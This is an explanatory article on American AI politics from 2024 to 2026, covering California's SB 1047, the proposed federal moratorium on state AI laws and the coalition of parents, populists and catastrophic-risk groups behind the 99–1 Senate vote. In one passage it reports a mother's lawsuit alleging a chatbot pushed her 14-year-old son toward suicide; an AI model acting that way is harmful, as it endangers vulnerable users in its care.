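# Child safety and anti-Big-Tech framings in cross-partisan AI coalitions, 2024–2026

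## American AI law and the groups in dispute by the end of 2024

Between 2024 and 2026, fear for children who use chatbots and anger at large technology firms drew new people into American disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). Parents' groups, populist politicians and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers, usually elected, who can investigate and sue companies) ended up on the same side as catastrophic-risk advocates, who worry mainly that AI could cause mass casualties or escape human control. The best-known result came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the "moratorium", a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, from a budget bill.

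These allies opposed the same proposal for different reasons. Each had its own framing, meaning the harm, victim and culprit it chose to emphasise. A framing that wins a vote can also determine what the law covers, so a campaign about children could help people worried about catastrophe pass a law but could also leave catastrophic risks out of it. In 2024 the groups were still mostly pursuing separate bills.

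### State law and federal preemption

American states hold the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general authority, but the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above conflicting state law. When federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023) describes two ways it happens. Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute, or a court can infer preemption because federal rules already fill the field, because nobody could obey both sets of rules at once, or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A preempting statute can also contain a savings clause, which exempts certain kinds of state law. In the AI disputes, people usually called such a clause a carve-out.

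Congress normally preempts state laws by replacing them with federal rules. In the late 1980s, when many states were considering food-labelling bills, manufacturers lobbied for a single national label. The George H. W. Bush administration was sceptical until legislators wrote tough federal rules and let the states enforce them. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, see the same bargain behind much of the past century's technology law. It becomes possible when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any one federal rule.

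Preemption without a replacement removes state rules and puts no federal rule in their place. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete that criticized the moratorium, said Congress had never really done this before. Fu and Phillips-Robins claim only that Congress does not typically do it. Their wording is safer, because in 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services while also cutting back federal regulation of airlines. They also question whether such preemption is legal, since they read Supreme Court precedent as letting Congress forbid states to legislate in a field only if it also regulates the private actors in that field. Without a proposed federal rule whose content they can negotiate, supporters of regulation can bargain only for carve-outs.

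Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Most were narrow. Seventeen states restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and 22 banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual imagery. Only Colorado enacted a broad statute, aimed at discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. At the end of the year, no state had a law in force against catastrophic risk from advanced models. A blanket federal ban on state AI laws would therefore have displaced protections against sexual abuse but no laws against catastrophic risk.

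### How a budget bill moves through the Senate

Most contested bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Budget reconciliation avoids this requirement. Congress first adopts a budget resolution directing named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The committees' proposals then usually go into a single bill. Senate debate on that bill is limited to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it. Congress has taken up 29 such bills since 1980 and enacted 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026).

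The Byrd Rule keeps other business out of these bills. A senator may object to a provision that changes neither spending nor revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary parts. Four other tests cover matters such as committee jurisdiction and Social Security. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, reviews the draft beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), a provision can pass the spending-and-revenue test if it belongs to the "terms and conditions" under which the government pays out money. Anyone who hopes to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI therefore has a reason to write the ban as a condition on a federal grant.

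When debate time runs out, senators can still offer any number of amendments that are relevant to the bill and do not add to the deficit. In this process, called a vote-a-rama, they vote on the amendments back to back, usually after two minutes of explanation each, until none remain. A single senator can use it to force colleagues to take a public position on one provision of a bill that party leaders would rather pass whole.

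### What four groups wanted in 2024

Catastrophic-risk advocates wanted binding duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They asked for testing before release, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down and protection for employees who report dangers. The harms they had in mind had not happened yet, which made their case harder to argue.

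At the start of 2024, child-safety advocates, including parents' groups, family organisations and campaigners against digital harms to minors, were focused mainly on social media. Their main federal goal was to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a long-pending bill on platforms' duties toward minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. State legislatures had already moved quickly against AI-generated sexual images. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, were not yet central to the debate.

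Populist critics on both the left and the right set ordinary people against an elite, in this case the large technology firms. The AI Now Institute, a research group on the left of this debate, complained that talk of existential risk had often overshadowed the material harms of corporate control over AI. It added that the safety efforts that followed were mostly voluntary and industry-led, and tied governments more closely to the companies. On the right, the older grievance was censorship by online platforms. Federal antitrust cases against Google and Meta continued from the Biden administration into Donald Trump's second term, and AI Now judged that under Trump they served to curb that censorship and did not address the AI industry's market power. Neither complaint was about losing control of AI, but some of these critics, such as the Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would oppose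 the moratorium in 2025.

Industry and its free-market allies wanted fewer state rules but had not settled on what should replace them. In May 2024 Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a blog post for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with some funding from Google and Amazon. *Obsolete* traces the later federal proposal to that post. In August a business coalition asked for "a national approach" in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), and cited its members' voluntary commitments to the White House as a sign of good faith. In December a bipartisan House task force raised the idea of pairing preemption with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said two months later, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

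### California's SB 1047

The main contest over AI safety in 2024 took place in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February. The bill was framed around catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of dangers including human extinction. It describes the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

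The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations at a cost above $10 million. A state agency could revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar figures would rise only with inflation.

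The developer's duties all referred back to a defined term, "critical harm". It meant one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them
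- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Harm to an individual user, child or adult, fell far below that line.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the capability for a full shutdown and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who would also have enforced the act. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10%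 of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. By its own terms, the act would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

These terms were softer than Wiener's original ones. The June version required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk and created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. By August, the bill required "reasonable care" instead and no longer included the division or a penalty for perjury.

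Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means promoting it and working on it with its author: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action had little to do with catastrophic risk, the bill's narrow subject. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, it was a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, and somebody combined that request with the bill's safety proposals. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which joined later, also had a different concern. The blog reads its letter to the governor as mainly about AI copying performers and taking their work.

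The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and his company xAI. Anthropic, a frontier developer that presents itself as safety-minded, eventually wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, attributed the intense lobbying to the fact that, with no federal law in place, the bill would have set a de facto national standard.

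The more damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly attacked the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about its effect on California's "innovation economy". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that she supported governance against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but had concerns about this proposal. Those letters made it politically easier for Newsom, a Democrat, to veto a bill that Democratic legislators had passed.

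The bill did well in the legislature. The state Senate approved an early version 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Polls also showed support, though the results depended on who wrote the question. After opponents circulated a survey with loaded wording, people from both sides drafted a neutral version together, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten.

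Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act. But he said any rule had to be based on evidence and guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", the phrase Lofgren had used in August.

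Supporters did not believe this explanation. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the bill's opponents had asked for guarantees that small models would be exempt, so hardly anyone wanted the stricter bill that the veto message implied. The blog thought the veto was better explained by Newsom's debts to technology donors, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had helped organise the defence against the 2021 campaign to recall the governor and who apparently lobbied against the bill. The evidence for that is circumstantial. The message is more useful as a guide to what a governor under pressure would sign. Newsom noted that he had approved more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, all on "specific, known risks", including deepfakes, privacy and disruption at work. A bill about weapons and runaway models did not fit that category, because nobody could point to a victim. Newsom then convened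 a working group on frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records, and Wiener introduced a new bill the following year.

SB 1047 had the support of scientists, a union, a youth movement and Elon Musk, but not of most large AI developers or the Democratic Party's national leaders. None of its three sponsors was a parents' or family organisation, and the Assembly committee named no such group among the bill's main supporters. The bill's definition of harm did not cover harm to an individual child, so its supporters had no harmed child or bereaved parent to present to the governor.

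Some on the losing side concluded that they needed more allies. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host close to the catastrophic-risk community, asked whether it should join "a popular front" for a much larger bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners on disinformation and AI ethics. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, warned against this "unholy alliance", which he thought might well succeed and would turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause". The blog Astral Codex Ten was more open to the idea, noting that the socialist magazine *Jacobin* had covered the bill fairly and summed up the fight as "capitalism versus humanity". The possible partners that the three discussed were mostly on the left, and neither Wiblin's list nor Ball's included parents, churches or Republicans.

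## The proposed ban on state AI laws, from House text to the 99–1 vote

Parents, churches and Republicans entered the dispute in 2025, when Congress considered stopping the states from regulating AI. The plan began as a think-tank proposal and became a clause in President Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The clause failed in the Senate seven weeks after a House committee first published it. Before then, its sponsors rewrote it several times, changing which state laws it covered and what a state would lose by keeping them.

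### From Thierer's proposal to the House vote

Thierer set out the idea in a 2024 R Street Institute post, *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which called for a pause on new federal and state rules. Congress would not create a general AI regulator or allow licensing schemes or open-ended liability for algorithms, and it would override state rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would stay in force. Thierer also thought a federal standard would need exceptions for areas of traditional state authority, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restrained taxes on online commerce, as one precedent, and California's bill on frontier models as one reason to act quickly.

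Several companies asked the federal government to limit state AI laws in early 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, according to Obsolete's comparison of the replies. OpenAI wanted federal preemption of state laws with a "purely voluntary" national framework, while Google wanted preemption with national rules on frontier models. Meta wanted to displace state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to stop states from restricting model development. The trade group TechNet proposed a moratorium limited to state laws about developing frontier models, lasting only until national standards existed. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, but neither its own reply nor Microsoft's mentioned preemption.

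Congress then wrote a much broader version than TechNet's. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the largest companies all wanted a general ban but feared that asking for one would look greedy, while Andreessen Horowitz simply asked for one. An unnamed political consultant to the ban's opponents said the companies had mainly hoped to make state legislators doubt whether their bills would survive. Both sources had a stake in the outcome, and nobody else has confirmed their accounts.

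On 3 April, Thierer (2025) proposed a moratorium on state AI laws to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) reports that the committee released its text late on Sunday 11 May and took it up that Tuesday. The text would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

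That last term covered much more than chatbots. The definition, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), included any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Ordinary credit scoring could meet it. The text exempted both laws that made AI easier to deploy and "generally applicable" laws that treated AI the same way as other tools doing a similar job. It did not include Thierer's carve-outs for education, insurance and law enforcement.

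Before the House floor vote, the sponsors added an exemption for any provision that carried a criminal penalty. *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a committee spokesperson as saying that the sponsors had consulted consumer protection groups and wanted to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. Concern for children had therefore already changed the bill in the House. But because the exemption covered only criminal penalties, the ban would still have applied to a state law that used civil penalties to make a company design its chatbot more safely.

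Jay Obernolte had said in February that Congress could not preempt state laws without a federal law to replace them, but he now defended a ban that would do that. He argued that the ban would help small companies and that state legislators, attached to their own frameworks, were keeping Congress from passing a national one. He said states could still apply fraud and deception laws that did not single out AI. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the clause but lost in the Rules Committee. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214.

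Most of the attention had gone to taxes and spending, and at least one Republican, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a July 2025 report for The Verge, says she added that she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so party leaders had to take her threat seriously.

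### Cruz's condition on broadband money

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, took charge of the clause. He had raised the idea at a hearing in May, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him how hard it would be to comply with 50 sets of rules. The House version was clearly vulnerable under the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budgetary matter out of reconciliation bills, because the ban did not depend on the $500 million for new Commerce Department computer systems that accompanied it.

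On 5 June Cruz's committee published a version that used the "terms and conditions" route. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in underserved areas, and made the moratorium a condition of receiving the money. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (Haykel, 2025), found the Senate and House versions otherwise largely similar, except that the Senate text dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. This change put state criminal laws on AI-generated abuse images back in doubt.

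The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, approved the clause on 21 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Even supporters of the bill, including Vice President JD Vance and the Republican senator John Cornyn, had predicted its removal, according to Obsolete. The approved text replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause", as Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) noted.

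The ruling did not settle whether the condition covered only the new $500 million for BEAD or also the program's existing $42.45 billion, which Congress had provided in 2021 and the Commerce Department had already allotted to the states. On 25 June, Cruz's committee insisted that a state could avoid the pause by declining the new funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*.

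Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found two ways in which the old money could still be at risk:

- A state that accepted any part of the $500 million would be bound by the pause. If it then broke the pause, even unintentionally, the Commerce Department could take back its entire BEAD grant, old money included.
- A state that refused the new money might be caught too. If the department withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and later reissued it, the reissued grant would carry the condition.

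MacDonough had similar doubts. She met Cruz and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, on the night of 25 June, and Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported the next day that she wanted a rewrite. On 27 June Senate Democrats announced her decision that the clause could stay as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) quotes the decision.

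Cruz's side revised the text again, and Obsolete judged that the revision protected states that refused the new money. Cantwell disagreed, arguing on 30 June that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could force states to take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans unless they did. Cruz's office called this wrong, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). But both offices accepted that a state that took the new money and then broke the pause could also lose its old money.

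That risk was much greater for some states than for others. Montana and New York were due similar totals from BEAD, but Obsolete calculated that the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and only 0.3% of New York's. These are one-time grants, so the percentages overstate the annual loss to either state. The law professor Gabriel Weil pointed out that in many states the governor alone could accept the deal and bind later governors to it.

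Rural, Republican-led states therefore had the strongest reason to take the money, though they were also the least likely to regulate AI. Supporters had promoted the ban as a defence against Democratic-led states. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) quotes Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, who wrote that it "stops blue states like California and New York". New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks. If Cruz was right that the pause was voluntary, New York could have given up its share of the $500 million and enforced that law anyway. Catastrophic-risk advocates had more to fear from the House version, which banned state AI laws directly.

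### Letters, petitions and the count of votes

State officials from both parties objected. StateScoop reported that more than 260 legislators from all 50 states signed a letter in early June warning that the ban would remove protections against harms such as deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination. Forty state attorneys general sent their own letter. In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the clause. Their letter was hard to describe as an attack on the president's bill, because Sanders had been press secretary in Trump's first term and the signatories were a majority of the country's Republican governors.

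Children's groups and AI safety groups campaigned together. On 17 June 2025, Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy organisation, announced a petition it had organised with Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and others (*More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, 2025). Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether and Encode supported the petition. Encode had sponsored SB 1047 when the group was called Encode Justice.

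The petition's organisers concentrated on harms that people could already see. Their announcement listed AI-generated sexual material, unsafe AI "companions" and the collection of children's data. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, spoke of transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. But Haykel had also written, in a white paper that Carson's group published eleven days earlier, that the ban would curb laws like SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The group did not oppose preemption in principle. Haykel wrote that a single federal standard could lower costs for small companies, but objected to removing state laws without replacing them.

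Parents whose children had died after harm online made the most personal appeal, a kind that SB 1047's supporters had lacked. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes her letter to lawmakers, in which she called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

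Other opponents included the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm, the House Freedom Caucus and a coalition of more than 140 civil society groups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke with most of his peers and called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*. Supporters had more money for advertising. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had funded with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements.

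In the Senate, these objections mattered only if they persuaded a few Republicans. If MacDonough had ruled against the clause, its supporters would have needed 60 votes to keep it, and Republicans held 53 seats. The 47 Democrats and allied independents could have blocked it alone. Once she approved it, opponents needed a majority for an amendment to remove it. With all 100 senators voting, that meant 51 votes, or the 47 plus four Republicans. Three Republicans would have produced a 50–50 tie, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it.

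Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed the moratorium. Hawley disliked special treatment for large technology firms, while Paul objected to federal interference with the states. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had spoken against it since May. According to Obsolete, all three reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to remove it. Republicans Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also expressed concerns. Opponents still worried that Thune could lose a vote on the moratorium and then restore it in a final amendment full of other Republican priorities.

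### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn was the senator Cruz most needed to win back. She had made children's online safety one of her main causes, and she represented Nashville's country music industry. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects artists against AI copies of their voices and images.

She had already privately offered Cruz a two-year pause, according to Axios, which saw the proposal. It would have exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, along with laws on children's online safety and rules on civil lawsuits for injury. The exemption for existing laws would have left a Tennessee court little to interpret.

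The agreement that the two senators announced on Sunday 29 June cut the pause from ten years to five. It expanded the exemption for generally applicable laws, rather than exempting existing laws, by naming examples such as laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But such laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", as quoted in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

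Blackburn announced that the new text would exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", and dropped her plan to have the clause removed. Axios reported that she also looked forward to working with Cruz on the Kids Online Safety Act. Without her vote, an amendment to remove the clause would fail 49–51 if Hawley and Paul were the only Republicans to join the Democrats.

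At 9:55 that night, the Institute for Law & AI published a second commentary under the main title *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). It examined how the compromise would affect the law Blackburn most wanted to save.

The ELVIS Act restricts AI, so it would have needed an exemption to survive the ban. The compromise listed voice and likeness laws among its exemptions, but a condition about burden at the end of the list made the Act's exemption uncertain. The condition might have applied to every kind of law on the list or only to the last item, common law (the rules that judges develop case by case). Arnold and Bullock thought it applied to the whole list, because a comma separated it from "common law" and because it made little sense to worry that something as general as common law would burden AI in particular.

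The ELVIS Act would then have to pass the burden test, and they thought it would probably fail. It was aimed almost entirely at AI systems and their output, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its costs, making the burden disproportionate in the ordinary sense of the word. Because the test barred "undue or disproportionate" burdens, a law could fail even if its burden was entirely reasonable. The same reasoning threatened state laws on AI-generated child abuse material, and would give companies an argument against any law written specifically to deal with a new danger from AI.

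The companies could probably have made that argument themselves. Bullock and Arnold had pointed out that the clause forbade states from enforcing certain laws and did not say that losing grant money was the only penalty. Courts had read similar language in the airline deregulation law as letting private companies sue to block state rules. So if Tennessee tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a voice-cloning company, the company could cite the moratorium in its defence or sue first in federal court. Arnold and Bullock's *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025) added that letting companies sue might itself break the Byrd Rule, because a company's right to sue is not a necessary condition of a grant to a state. MacDonough had apparently not ruled on that point.

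Supporters of the compromise read it differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the named examples as clarifications, since generally applicable laws were already exempt. It predicted that the exemption would be too wide and that states would find ways to pass AI rules under other names. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, told Reason that the longer exemption made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive.

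Chilson had a point, since a judge could more easily exempt a law on voices if the statute mentioned voices. But R Street's argument works best for general laws, such as a ban on deceptive trade practices. R Street does not explain how a law directed mainly at AI could pass a test of whether it burdened AI disproportionately. Arnold and Bullock called their reading only the most likely one, and no court ever had to choose between the readings. Even a state that expected to win would have faced lawsuits first, and if it had taken the new money, a loss could have put its broadband grant at risk.

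### 30 June

*Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that advocacy groups passed the commentary to Senate leaders on Monday 30 June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements compiled by Cantwell's office, shows how widely its argument had spread. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a loophole left even the ELVIS Act exposed. A coalition of more than 130 organisations wrote that laws passed in response to AI "burden AI systems by design" and so fell outside the exemption.

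Opposition from Common Sense Media, the best-known children's advocacy group, was especially damaging to the deal because Cruz and Blackburn were offering an exemption meant to protect children. The group said the senators had written the new language without its input and urged the Senate to reject it. A dockworkers' union, a ministry of the United Church of Christ and the National Conference of State Legislatures also opposed the compromise that day. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole clause.

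Steve Bannon and Mike Davis led a separate campaign on the populist right. Nguyen's hour-by-hour report on it relies mostly on interviews with the two men. Bannon, a former Trump adviser, hosts the podcast *War Room* and regularly directs its listeners to pressure Republican politicians. Davis, a conservative lawyer, runs an advocacy group called the Article III Project. By their account, Davis called Bannon at eight in the morning, told him the compromise was worse than the original, and asked for the first hour of the show. Bannon had thought the matter was settled because Blackburn had agreed to the deal.

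On air they called the clause an "AI amnesty" and told listeners to contact their senators. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology firms, used the same phrase in its statement to Cantwell's office. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts, but he is the only source for those figures. Members of the Internet Accountability Project, another group on the Trump-supporting right, also phoned conservative lawmakers "aggressively" in the final hours, according to *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium*, an account by their ally the Tech Oversight Project.

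Bannon says that he spoke to Blackburn after the morning broadcast, promised her his audience's support and told her that she did not have to compromise. Her spokeswoman, Audrey Cook, disputed that he had talked Blackburn out of the deal. The call may have taken place without causing Blackburn's change of mind, and she was hearing objections from several groups. In *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, attributed her decision to an outcry from child-safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans.

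The timing of Blackburn's change of mind is better documented. At 2 p.m. a Republican-connected lobbyist on the other side texted Nguyen that Blackburn seemed about to offer an amendment to remove the clause. Around 6 p.m. Bannon told his listeners that she would vote against it. A Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported the deal, but Bannon said she had just told him otherwise by phone. She confirmed her opposition at 8 p.m. in a statement that the current language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said the provision could let "Big Tech" go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

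That phrase combined three constituencies. She had included parents and musicians in her argument since May, and the third group reflected an older Republican complaint about online censorship. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, so she did not reject preemption itself.

Blackburn filed her amendment with Cantwell at nine that night. She, Hawley and Paul brought the number of senators opposing the ban to 50. Susan Collins of Maine then joined as a co-sponsor, becoming the fourth Republican opponent. Cruz told a reporter there was still time left that night.

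The remaining uncertainty was whether Trump would publicly back the compromise. Cruz later told the Senate that the president had called it "a terrific agreement". A public endorsement might have brought some Republicans back, and Nguyen reports a rumour that one would come at one in the morning, but Trump made no statement that night. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Nobody else has confirmed those texts or said what effect they had.

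Republican staff members and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved the credit for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, told her that things had gone "basically" as the two men described on *War Room*, and sent her a link to the show. His endorsement is notable because he belongs to a different part of the alliance, but the link suggests that he relied at least partly on the two men's own account.

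### The vote of 1 July

The Senate had been voting on amendments since Monday morning when it reached Blackburn's shortly after four on Tuesday. She argued that Congress had failed to pass laws on privacy, deepfakes and AI, but that "our states" had. Cruz withdrew the compromise and said that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He blamed outside interests, naming China, California's Gavin Newsom and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien point out that he didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him.

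He then voted to remove his own provision, as did every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Some of the 99 had supported the moratorium and had expected to win until Monday evening. Once four Republicans had defected and the president had stayed silent, the remaining supporters had nothing to gain by defending a clause that was going to lose. Blackburn's amendment was the first to pass of at least 45 that night.

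Tillis's vote to keep the moratorium is harder to explain, because news reports of the vote don't include his reasons. He had objected to the wider bill's cuts to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and had announced on Sunday that he would not seek re-election. He said that this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". He wasn't talking about AI, but his decision to retire explains why he could vote alone.

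Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version by 218 to 214 on 3 July, according to Inside Privacy, and Trump signed it the next day.

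## Competing explanations of the moratorium's defeat

Populists, AI safety groups, child-safety advocates and defenders of states' rights can all claim some credit for the defeat. The positions Republicans had taken before the evening of 30 June, and what changed that day, help to show how much each group mattered. The final count doesn't, because most of the 99 senators voted after the outcome was clear.

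### Why 99–1 overstates the opposition

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute denied that the vote was a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept their doubts quiet reveal them once others do. In his account, Blackburn's withdrawal had thrown Senate Republicans into disarray, and their leaders needed them united for the vote on the whole bill. The leaders therefore intended a 100–0 vote for removal, a result so lopsided that nobody would mistake it for the real division. Tillis, who had played little part in the dispute, then voted against removal. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

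Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose main concern is catastrophic risk, first thought that senators had rushed to abandon the clause because they knew it looked bad. After reading Chilson, he changed the ending of his post, *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025), and wrote that he saw "no reason not to believe him". He still argued that a smaller series of defections must have come first, because party leaders would stage a unified vote only once they knew they had lost.

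Chilson had supported the moratorium and so had a motive to make the loss look narrow, but other reporting fits his account. Republican leaders were still short of votes for the whole bill. The Washington Times (2025) reports that shortly after 3:30 a.m. Thune was still trying to win over Lisa Murkowski of Alaska on cuts to food aid. In the Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat* (2025), Baobao Zhang, who studies the politics of AI at Syracuse University, suggested that the administration may have given up the moratorium to pass the rest of the bill by 4 July.

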